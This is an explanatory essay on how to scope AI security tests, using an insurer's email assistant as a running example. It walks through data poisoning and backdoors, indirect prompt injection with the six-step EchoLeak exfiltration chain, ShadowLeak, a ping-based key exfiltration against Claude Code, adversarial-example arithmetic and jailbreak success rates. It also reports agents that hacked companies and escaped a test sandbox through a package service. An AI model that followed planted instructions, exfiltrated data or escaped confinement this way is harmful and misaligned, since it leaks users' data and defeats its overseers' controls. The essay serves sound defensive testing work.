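# What to test when securing an AI system: the application, the algorithm or the training data

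## What an AI system is made of and what a security test examines

AI security testing is the search for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in an AI system. Testers attack the system, or inspect the data and code used to build it, and report what they find. Often a buyer or regulator is told only that the AI passed a security test, which is of little use unless they also know what the testers examined. The testers may have typed hostile requests into the finished product, attacked the model separately from the product, traced where the training data came from, or read the training code. Each of these tests is reasonable, but a system can pass any one of them and still have a serious fault elsewhere.

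The components of an AI system include the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the wider software around it, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish four parts: the training data, the learning algorithm, the trained model and the application.

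### An insurer's assistant, from data to application

An insurer might build an assistant that reads incoming claims email, searches the claim files and can send replies. It could start with an open-weight model, whose numerical weights anyone can download, run and alter. It could then fine-tune the model on several years of past claims, which means continuing its training on that smaller, specialised set of examples.

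The training data therefore comes in two parts. The original developer gathered the first and much larger part, probably by scraping public websites, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as common practice. The insurer has never seen this data. The second part is the insurer's own old letters, paired with the replies and decisions of its claims staff.

The learning algorithm is the code and procedure that turn those examples into a model. In outline, the program feeds an old letter into the model, compares the output with what the claims handler wrote, computes the size of the error (the "loss"), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this letter by letter, many thousands of times. The procedure also depends on software libraries and a random number generator, both of which Vassilev and colleagues list among the things an attacker might modify.

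Training produces a model, a set of files holding billions of numbers and a description of how to combine them. The model takes in text and produces text. It has no inbox and cannot open a claim file, so testing it alone only tests how it generates text.

The application supplies the rest of the system. When an email arrives, ordinary software places the email's text after a system prompt, a standing set of instructions from the insurer's developers. The model produces a search request. The software runs the search under the insurer's credentials and adds the files it finds to the model's input. The model then drafts a reply, and the software either sends it or holds it for a person to approve. The application also includes filters, permissions and logs around this loop.

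The developers' instructions, a stranger's email and the claim files all reach the model as a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the vulnerabilities in such applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it to the decades-old flaw behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

The four parts overlap. The claim archive, for instance, belongs to both the training data and the application. Copies of old claims were used in training and influenced the weights, while the application looks up the live files each time. If someone tampers with a live file, this changes what the assistant finds, and the insurer can undo the damage by correcting the file. But if the insurer has already used the tampered file in another round of fine-tuning, correcting it does not remove its effect on the weights.

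### Two senses of "algorithm"

A proposal to "test the algorithm" could refer to the learning algorithm or to the trained model. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) drew the same distinction, which they called "important and often overlooked", in a legal discussion of software that scores job or college applicants. Such software involves a "trainer" algorithm, which uses data to produce a scoring rule, and a "screener" algorithm, which is the scoring rule itself.

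The word "algorithm" is still used to mean a trained model. SiliconANGLE (2026), describing a US scheme for government review of advanced models, wrote that developers could submit "their algorithms", meaning trained models. Vassilev and colleagues use "ML model" and "algorithm" interchangeably and warn readers that they do. Context usually makes the meaning clear in a taxonomy, but it may not in a contract for a security test, where the two senses of "algorithm" require quite different work.

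People wrote the learning algorithm, and other people can read it. A tester can compare it with a trusted version, check what objective it minimises, and rerun it on known data to see whether roughly the same model comes out. Nobody can read billions of weights in that way, so a tester mostly has to run the trained model and watch what it does. (Strictly, Kleinberg and colleagues hold that reading code never suffices to determine what any algorithm will do. That limit covers training code too, but short code with comments in it is still far more legible than a file of numbers.)

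The difference matters for security because an attacker can exploit it. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body, describes an attack in which someone alters the learning algorithm so that the model errs on certain inputs but still performs correctly on the customer's test set. The insurer's usual acceptance test would not detect such an attack. The document lists the attack under the training stage, and lists only generic issues, none specific to machine learning, under model design and software build. A team that divided its work by stage could easily fail to assign anyone to check for an altered algorithm.

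### What attackers want and what they can reach

Security specialists usually sort harms into failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In ETSI's definitions, confidentiality is the assurance that only authorised people can access information, integrity is the assurance that information and the methods of processing it are accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can reach and use the system on demand. Confidentiality fails if the assistant sends a stranger another customer's medical report. Integrity fails if it tells a claimant that a rejected claim has been approved. Availability fails if a flood of hostile email stalls the inbox in the week after a storm.

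For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth aim, misuse, in which the attacker tries to obtain output that the owner meant to block. The familiar example is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse.

Which of these harms is likely depends on the attacker. A threat model is a written description of who might attack, what they can reach, what they know and what they want. One threat model for the insurer might describe a stranger who can send email to the claims inbox and wants other people's files. She knows from a press release which open-weight model the insurer started from, but she does not have the fine-tuned weights. Specialists call this a gray-box attack because her knowledge falls between full knowledge of the system (white-box) and almost none (black-box). Attacks that work on one model sometimes transfer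 to others, as Vassilev and colleagues note, so she can practice on the public model first.

A different threat model might involve a contractor who prepares past claims for fine-tuning. He can change what the assistant learns without ever sending it a message, so a test built around the stranger's emails would probably miss him.

The part that an attacker reaches also affects what the repair will cost.

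| Part | Typical attack | What the attacker must reach | Harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning: planted or altered examples | A source of the data, such as a website or the claim archive | Wrong decisions on chosen claims, or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) | Remove the bad examples and retrain |
| Learning algorithm and files | Altered training code, library or model file | The code store, a supplier or a download site | A faulty model despite clean data, or hostile code on the insurer's machines | Restore verified code and files, then rebuild |
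| Trained model | Jailbreak, or an adversarial example (an input altered to cause a wrong output) | The model's input; a copy of the weights helps | Wrong or forbidden output, or leaked training data | Train further or add filters; the fix is usually partial |
| Application | Indirect prompt injection: instructions hidden in an email | Anything the assistant reads | Leaked claim files or unauthorised replies | Narrow permissions, require approval, fix the software |

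The entries in the last column require very different amounts of work. A developer may need only an afternoon to withdraw the assistant's permission to write to unknown addresses. By contrast, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) describes the effect of malicious data points on a finished model as extremely difficult to undo without significant retraining, which takes a lot of reliable data and computing power. The insurer could perhaps repeat its own fine-tuning, but not the original developer's training run. If the poisoned data was used in that original run, the insurer's options are to switch to another base model or to limit what the faulty one can do.

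Limiting the damage is a reasonable choice. Vassilev and colleagues report that backdoors in a base model can survive a customer's fine-tuning. One way they list to reduce the risk is to treat models as untrusted components and design the application accordingly. The fault is then in the model, but developers deal with it in the application, so a test report must state which of the two it covers.

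### Deciding whether the system passed

The test object is the thing that a test examines and that its result applies to. In careless reports, the conclusion is about something other than what was tested. For example, testers might attack a product through its public interface, with all its filters on, and then report that "the model" resists jailbreaks. Their evidence supports only a claim about that product in that configuration.

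*AI security testing*, an open guide for security practitioners from the OWASP AI Exchange, advises testers to send attacks through the system's interface instead of directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters. It also advises using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in live use. This is sound advice for testing an application. But a developer who wants to know how well its model will resist attacks in someone else's product, where the filters haven't been chosen yet, has good reason to test the model without filters.

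A test also needs an oracle, the software-testing term for the rule or procedure a tester uses to decide whether a test passed. To test a premium calculator, for example, the tester compares its output with the known correct premium. AI systems seldom have a single right answer, and the oracle varies with the test method. OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes conventional penetration testing of the software, validation of the model against a set of expected inputs and outputs, and simulated attacks. Validation has the simplest oracle of the three because the expected outputs are known in advance, and the guide recommends it for detecting whether poisoning has permanently changed a model's behaviour.

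For simulated attacks, the guide suggests pairing each hostile input with a means of detection, such as a search pattern for a customer's phone number in the output. If a harmful output matches no obvious pattern, another model or a person has to judge it. Under the guide's rule, a test fails if the severity of the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. If an attack succeeds but sets off an alert, the tester may consider how quickly staff would respond. The verdict therefore involves a business judgement, and two competent testers could reach different verdicts from the same logs.

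They could also disagree because they chose different test objects. Suppose a hostile email contains an instruction for the insurer's assistant to forward another customer's file. The model follows the instruction and drafts the message, but the application blocks it because the address is not on record. A tester of the trained model would record a failure, while a tester of the application might well record a pass. Conversely, under the OWASP guide, a search component that returns files the user has no right to see fails its test even if the model then does not use them.

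The output of these models also varies from run to run, so a single attempt is weak evidence. The guide recommends that testers repeat their attacks and, for systems that act through tools, report success rates instead of a single pass or fail. Suppose a hostile email works on 1 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent. A tester who tries it 100 times has a 37 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while an attacker who sends 500 such emails has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). A report of no successful attacks is therefore informative only if it includes the number of attempts.

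### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

"AI security testing" can mean testing whether someone can attack an AI system, or testing whether an AI model could help someone attack other computers or attack them by itself. ETSI's threat ontology covers both, since it includes AI as an attack target and as a threat agent.

Most of the government testing that made headlines in 2026 concerned attacks carried out using AI. On 2 June, President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to set up a classified process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*). The resulting tests are voluntary. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that they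 measure the offensive abilities of frontier models before release.

The administration settled the details in early August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that this came days after Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The White House did not immediately explain the metrics or how it would report results. By 10 September it had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

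For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government institutes used several tests, including a benchmark that gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete working exploit. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated, well-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title broke in on every completed run, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

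AISI ran those tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. The scores on the simulated network indicate how much damage a model could do without its safeguards, which concerns attacks with AI. They do not show whether an outsider can get round those safeguards with a jailbreak, which would be an attack on AI. A low score should not reassure the insurer either, because an assistant that cannot write a working exploit can still email a claim file to a stranger. From here on, "security testing" means testing for attacks on AI.

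## The case for testing the whole application

People who favour testing the finished application start from how attackers behave. A thief who wants the insurer's claim files does not care whether she gets them by tricking the model, guessing an administrator's password or finding an unsecured database. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper on red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write that attackers "exploit the weakest link in a system", whether or not that link involves AI. A red team that tests only the model, or only the ordinary software around it, restricts itself in a way that real attackers do not.

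### What AI and cyber red teams leave out

Sinha and colleagues support this by comparing 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on the older practice of cyber red teaming, looking at which stages of a test each paper reports. All the AI papers describe an attack on an AI component. None reports the pre-engagement stage (agreeing scope, rules and a threat model with the system's owner), scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. The cyber papers cover more stages, but none describes a team exploiting an AI component.

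If the insurer hired a team that used the methods in the AI papers, the team would learn how the model responds to hostile text but not whether the claims database accepts requests from anyone on the office network. A team that used the methods in the cyber papers would check the database but not the model.

Papers are an imperfect guide to what testers do. An academic who jailbreaks a public chatbot has no client to agree rules with, so the missing pre-engagement stage may reflect how researchers publish more than how commercial teams work. But Sinha and colleagues find that open-source tools for AI red teaming also mostly leave out the software around the model, so a commercial team that uses them will probably miss it too.

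Sinha and colleagues' argument about repairs is perhaps stronger. Many weaknesses in models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples against image classifiers for over a decade and made little progress on robustness. Sinha and colleagues compare this to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general patch. The industry responded to Spectre by patching particular exploits, making attacks harder and adding layers of defence. If a model's defences lie largely in the system around it, testing the model alone leaves out most of them.

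Some specialists reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centres and bug bounties, and that the habits of cybersecurity would hold back a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest path, however defenders classify it. This is a good reason to examine the whole system, but it does not show that one team must do everything or that specialised work on models is unnecessary. They themselves propose combining AI and cybersecurity expertise.

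*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), by Wang, Knight and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, reaches a similar conclusion. It distinguishes the model from the product built on it, and the product from the wider system, which includes monitoring, staff and users. It argues that red teams should attack the product from end to end, because a model that is safe by itself can become dangerous once it can run code or make payments. It also points to defences that exist only in the wider system, which a test of the model alone would miss. For example, a company that runs its own service can spot a malicious user and close the account, or block a new jailbreak within days of its discovery.

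### Context that the model cannot see

Another argument is that a model may not have the information needed to recognise misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing emails. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, but so do many honest emails. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the person requesting the email doesn't have to show the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in places such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

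Their essay is about safety, and mainly about misuse by the person giving the instructions. They think that the argument extends to many other failures, among which they list prompt injection, "though less strongly", and they do not work out the details. (Cullen O'Keefe disputes the original claim even for safety.)

For security, the argument seems only about half right. Suppose someone emails the insurer's assistant asking it to send a claim file to a new address. The request is routine if the address belongs to the claimant's solicitor, but it could be theft if it belongs to someone else. As with the phishing email, the model can't determine which from the wording alone. But while a phisher hides the context from the model, the insurer wants to supply it, and its software can look up the address and label the email as external. Some hostile instructions are also easy to recognise, and a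 model that ignores them is safer in any application. Testing the model can therefore measure something useful about prompt injection, but it can't determine whether a particular action was authorised.

### How a stranger's email becomes an instruction

Application testers have more evidence about indirect prompt injection than about any other attack. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 128 papers on the security of agents, applications in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It classes indirect prompt injection as an attack by an external adversary, who cannot send the agent a request but can alter something it will later read.

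An attacker plants text in an email, a web page or a shared document. When a user later makes a request that leads the application to fetch that text, the application adds it to the same input as the developers' instructions and the user's request. If the model treats the planted text as a request, it produces an answer or a tool call of the attacker's choosing, and the application carries out any tool call with the user's permissions.

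The attack is worth attempting because the assistant has permission to open the insurer's claim files, which a stranger cannot do herself. If she gave the same text to the model on its own, with no files and no way to send anything, it would only produce some odd text. The damage depends both on how readily the model follows planted text and on what the application lets it do next.

An attacker doesn't always need to plant instructions, and Kim and colleagues list the injection of malicious data as a separate attack. A fraudster might send the insurer an email that gives his own bank account number as the claimant's. A model that never follows planted instructions could still copy the number into a payment form. Testing whether the model follows such instructions would not cover this attack, and the obvious defence is ordinary software that compares the number with the one on record.

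### EchoLeak, link by link

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an indirect prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats to answer questions. They reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. It became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public list of vulnerabilities. The researchers named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it in *EchoLeak* as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit against a production system, meaning the victim did not have to open a link or approve anything. Microsoft knew of no attacker who had used it against customers. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*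 (2026).

Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the chain from the account by Aim's own researchers, which Ravia (2025) published as *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. In outline, it had six links:

1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injection misses the message, because it reads like business instructions to a human recipient.
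2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. The retrieval software selects the email as relevant and adds it to the model's input, next to internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions, takes sensitive material from its input and writes it into a web address in its answer.
4. A filter that should remove external links from answers fails to recognise the way in which this one is formatted.
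5. The employee's chat window treats the address as the location of an image and tries to load it automatically.
6. The browser may load images only from approved sites. The attacker's server is not among them, but a Microsoft Teams service is, and that service will fetch other addresses on request. It contacts the attacker's server, and the sensitive material arrives as part of the address.

Only the third link is in the model that writes the answers. The classifier in the first link is a separate trained model that Microsoft placed in front of it. A test of the answer-writing model alone would not have included the mailbox, retrieval software, link filter, chat window or list of approved sites. It could have shown that the model sometimes follows instructions in the documents it reads, which is useful to know, but not whether company data could get out. If the link filter had recognised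 the format, or if the list of approved sites had left out the Teams service, the model could have made the same mistake without a zero-click leak.

Microsoft's classification of the flaw is consistent with this. In GCVE's public record, *CVE-2025-32711*, the company filed it under a general class of injection weakness, in which software passes output to another component without neutralising the special elements in it. This class also includes flaws in software that doesn't use AI.

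However, a test of the web software alone would have done no better. Ravia describes the chain as a mixture of traditional and AI vulnerabilities, with the AI ones at its core. A conventional tester might have noticed the Teams service and the gap in the link filter, but might well have rated both as minor, assuming that nobody outside the company could control Copilot's answers. They became serious only because an outsider could control those answers by sending an email.

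Even when testers examine the whole application, they can miss an attack by monitoring the wrong place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated tests. The agent itself sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so the traffic might never appear in the user's browser or in a company's monitoring of its own machines. A tester who watched only the employee's computer could have missed the attack and passed the application.

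### Treating the model as untrusted

Some researchers now advise designers of agents to assume that the model will fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and elsewhere, compares the model to a program that an operating system runs without trusting it. The program can request any file, but the operating system decides whether to open it. Likewise, each action the model requests should go to a "reference monitor", separate software that checks the request against a written policy and then allows or blocks it.

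Under the paper's definition, there is therefore no security violation if the monitor blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect, however badly the model behaved. So the insurer's assistant passes in the earlier example of the blocked email.

As evidence, the researchers identify the long-established security principles broken in each of eleven real attacks on agents. In all eleven, information moved somewhere that a sound policy would have forbidden. One attack targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for human approval before running many of the commands that could contact unknown sites. Its developers had mistakenly exempted "ping", a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that ping performs. The mistake was one entry in a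 list of approved commands, which a test of the model alone would not have covered.

The paper's main reason for not relying on the model is that persistent attackers have kept getting round developers' attempts to train models to separate instructions from data. Testing such a model measures how often it fails against the attacks the testers happened to try. A written policy is easier to examine, since a tester can read it and check the monitor against it. The tester could even replace the model with a script that requests every forbidden action in turn. The result would still apply if the insurer changed its model, provided the policy and the monitor stayed the same.

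The eleven cases are limited evidence because the researchers explain in hindsight how sound design could have stopped each attack, but did not build the defences or measure how much usefulness would be lost. They also say that nobody yet knows how to turn a request in ordinary language into a precise policy with any guarantee that the two match. If a claims handler tells the assistant to "send the claimant whatever they need", somebody or something has to decide which files that covers. How well such designs contain a weak model is another question.

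The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are a harder case for this view, because they escaped from an environment that OpenAI had built to confine them. They had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service for downloading software packages that could make outside requests for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to check every route, not as evidence that confinement cannot work. Either way, testers who examine the whole application have to include the shared services around it, which may belong to another team or company.

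### Four agents with the same model

The incidents above are cases that somebody chose to publish. In May 2026, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of four open-source agents, described in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Agents of this type, which OpenClaw made popular, run on the user's own machine, have access to files and accounts, and accept third-party add-ons called skills. The team sorted such agents into four designs and tested the most popular of each on GitHub.

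They gave all four the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and wrote sixteen attacks. The attacker could message the agent in some of them and had written a malicious skill in others. The goals included reading another user's data, changing the agent's configuration and deleting its logs. Each attack began on a virtual machine reset to the same clean state. They judged the attacks with a monitor inside the operating system, which recorded events such as a write to a protected file, so the verdict did not depend on the agent's account of what it had done. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

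| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features, easy to use | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rebuilt with security as the priority | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | As little code as possible | 7 | 8 | 1 |

These four products all used the same model, so a test of the model would have given them the same score, but the number of successful attacks ranged from seven to sixteen. Two attacks worked on every agent. One let a user extract another user's private data, and the other let an attacker get the agent to message an outsider. The counts don't measure risk, because the team designed the attacks to probe particular protections, and IronClaw avoided four attacks only because it lacked the relevant features.

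Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. With GPT-5.5, a more capable model from OpenAI, six attacks still succeeded against IronClaw. Only five succeeded against OpenClaw, down from sixteen, but the team did not adapt its OpenClaw attacks to the new model, so five is probably too low. They conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That is fair for IronClaw, but it understates the model's effect on OpenClaw, where the better model apparently stopped many attacks that the application's own controls should have stopped.

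In the same data, five attacks that failed against GPT-5.5 inside OpenClaw succeeded against it inside IronClaw. This is thin evidence, because each attack was tried at most three times, but it suggests that a model that behaves well in one application may not do so in another. The researchers do not make this argument for application testing.

### One configuration at a time

The most common objection to application testing is that each test covers a single configuration, and these results also illustrate that problem. Pirch and colleagues tested particular versions of the four agents, mostly with default settings, and changing only the model cut OpenClaw's failures by two thirds. Kim and colleagues name seven features of an agent that affect its exposure: the outside data it reads, the sensitive data it can reach, who determines its sequence of steps, the actions it can take, its memory,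 its tools and its user interface. If the insurer later let its assistant keep notes between conversations or display images in its answers, either change could open a route for attack that did not exist during testing. EchoLeak, for example, depended on images loading automatically.

A pass can also go out of date quickly. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak by the end of May 2025. On 7 August, Spain's national cybersecurity institute listed another flaw through which Microsoft 365 Copilot could disclose information (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025)), and on 9 October it listed a critical one in Copilot with the same 9.3 score as EchoLeak (INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025)). The entries do not show whether these flaws already existed in May or arrived with later changes, but the difference would have mattered little to a customer relying on a clean test from June.

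Tests of models also go out of date, because developers replace models. But an application usually changes more often than the model inside it, so keeping its tests current does take more work. Automation reduces that work. With a setup like that of Pirch and colleagues, which restores a clean machine and reruns a fixed set of attacks, a team can repeat the tests after every update. This catches old attacks that start working again, though not new kinds of attack.

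Testers also benefit from knowing which safeguard was responsible for a pass. Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards in realistic conditions and also separately, under the testers' control, because one strong safeguard may mask a weakness in another. Suppose a strict filter stops every hostile email that the insurer's testers send. Six months later, someone loosens the filter because it is also blocking honest claimants. If the testers never tried the model without the filter, nobody knows how much protection the change removed. This is a good reason to test the model too, since a test of the application alone can hide information that its developers will need when they change it.

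### Models without an application

Developers of open-weight models have no single application to test. Thousands of companies may build on the same weights, each with its own instructions, tools and permissions. An attacker can also run the weights without any application, and so without the filters, monitoring and account bans that make the wider system worth testing. Wang and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can usually break a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning, and Sinha and colleagues add that developers cannot repair a model that others have already downloaded.

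How much this matters depends on who is doing the testing. The insurer has its own application and is worried about a stranger with an email account. Practising attacks on the public model does not let the attacker change the insurer's copy or turn off its filters. The insurer can test its assistant the same way whether the model's weights are public or secret.

The developer of the model is in a weaker position. It can build a few typical applications and attack those, which would give companies like the insurer some early warning but would cover only a sample of what people go on to build. It also has to decide whether to publish the weights, which depends on what someone could do with them directly. For that decision it has to test the model itself, including after the kind of fine-tuning an attacker would do.

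## The case for testing the trained model

Thousands of applications may use the same trained model, and a weakness in it can affect all of them. This is the main reason to test the model itself, even if some of those applications have already passed their own tests.

Suppose the insurer, a hospital and a travel agency have all built assistants on the same model, and the model readily follows instructions hidden in documents. Each company could discover this separately, or one team could test the model and warn all three. The more users a model has, the more duplicate work this avoids. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covers tests by the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that downloads of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. Other people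 then fine-tune such models and publish the results. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites now outnumber the contributions of the major US developers combined.

Weaknesses can also pass from one version of a model to the next. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model, so a company that upgraded would have kept the weakness.

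Usually only a model's developer can retrain it in full, and a customer that rents access to a closed model has no direct access to its weights. OpenAI used new training techniques to make GPT-6 Astra harder to jailbreak. In the company's tests, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote these tests itself, and they cover only one kind of misuse. But if the improvement is real, every application that moves to Astra gets it without any work by the application's developers.

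Cullen O'Keefe had this sort of intervention in mind when he replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety is not a property of models. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), he argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This modest claim leaves open which faults to address in the model and which to address elsewhere, except where the answer is obvious.

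As a rough guide, security testers should look for a fault in the model if many applications share the fault and retraining would reduce it.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) goes further and describes the aim of AI security testing as identifying vulnerabilities in AI models. It says testers also need to check how a model works with the components around it, but it does not cover this integration testing. A team that relied only on this document would have missed most of the EchoLeak chain.

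### Generating an attack

ETSI divides a model test into three tasks: designing hostile inputs, deciding when to stop testing, and judging the outputs. Most of its methods are for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the procedure is easiest to follow for these models.

Suppose the insurer has a small classifier that looks at photographs of damaged cars and estimates the probability that someone has edited them. A tester has a photograph that she knows to be edited, and wants to find out whether a slight alteration would get it past the classifier. She could try random alterations, but if she has the weights, she can calculate which way to change each pixel. One of the simplest techniques is the fast gradient sign method:

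x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's weights. L is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce by adjusting the weights. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attack leaves the weights fixed, keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

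An image of three pixels might have brightnesses of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies them by its weights, 2, −1 and 3, adds the results and subtracts 0.9. This gives a score of 1.0, which the logistic function converts into a 73 percent probability that the photograph is edited. The gradient of the loss is about (−0.54, 0.27, −0.81), so the signs are (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.25, the altered image is (0.35, 0.75, 0.15). Its score is −0.5 and the probability falls to 38 percent, so the classifier now classifies the photograph as genuine.

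Anyone would notice a change that large in a real photograph. But the score fell by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights (0.25 × 6 = 1.5), and a real photograph has many more pixels, each with its own weight. With 1,000 pixels and an average weight size of 2, an ε of 0.00075 would lower the score by the same amount. Many changes too small to see can therefore change the answer if they all push the score in the same direction.

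The method is fast but crude, and ETSI rates the quality of its examples as low. Better versions take many smaller steps and keep the total change within a limit. Testers without the weights can estimate the gradient from repeated queries, or train a substitute model and attack that, since adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another. Both approaches take more work, so some attacks are easier for a developer with the weights than for an outsider who has only the finished application.

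### Deciding when to stop

Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests have run. Neuron coverage, a similar measure for neural networks, is the share of neurons (the network's small computing units) that the test inputs have activated. ETSI warns that such measures alone are not enough to make a network more robust.

It also suggests setting a robustness target before testing begins. For a given image x, the target might be that the classifier gives the same label to every image x′ within a chosen distance δ of x (‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ). This makes results easy to judge, because the model fails if its answer changes when the alteration is too slight to change the right answer. Proving that a large network meets such a target for all possible images may take more computation than is feasible, and the target doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger changes the image by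 more than δ.

### Why language models need other methods

A tester can make a pixel 0.001 brighter, but text can't be changed by such small amounts. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker has to replace one whole token with another. The gradient may point to somewhere between two tokens, and the nearest real token can have quite a different effect.

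*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) considers current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. Its example is an attack that makes 256,000 queries, 512 at each of 500 steps, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. The paper generally recommends methods that work on the text directly. A program can vary past attempts and keep the most successful, a second model can learn to write attacks from feedback on its earlier ones, or people can write attacks by hand.

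Judging the results is harder too, and testers often give the job to another model. In *AVISE*, Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) ran 25 jailbreak tests this way on each of nine recent models and found all nine vulnerable to some degree. Their judging model was 92 percent accurate, which would mean about two wrong verdicts in every 25. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can also fool judging models, and for that reason checked their own successful attacks by hand.

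Text also has no obvious equivalent of δ, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. In practice, testers of language models usually stop after a set number of attempts.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Such a test usually measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal. Judging the risk from this rate also requires knowing how many attempts an attacker makes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 1 percent chance per attempt becomes a 63 percent chance over 100 attempts.

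Real attempts are not independent in this way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts:

| Attempts | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 4.7% chance | Measured on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% | 33.6% |
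| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because the targets vary in difficulty. Attacks on some succeed almost at once, while attacks on others fail however often the attacker tries. CAISI reported a similar pattern in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff tried to get an agent to carry out five malicious tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57 percent on one attempt to 80 percent over 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would have been practically certain to succeed.

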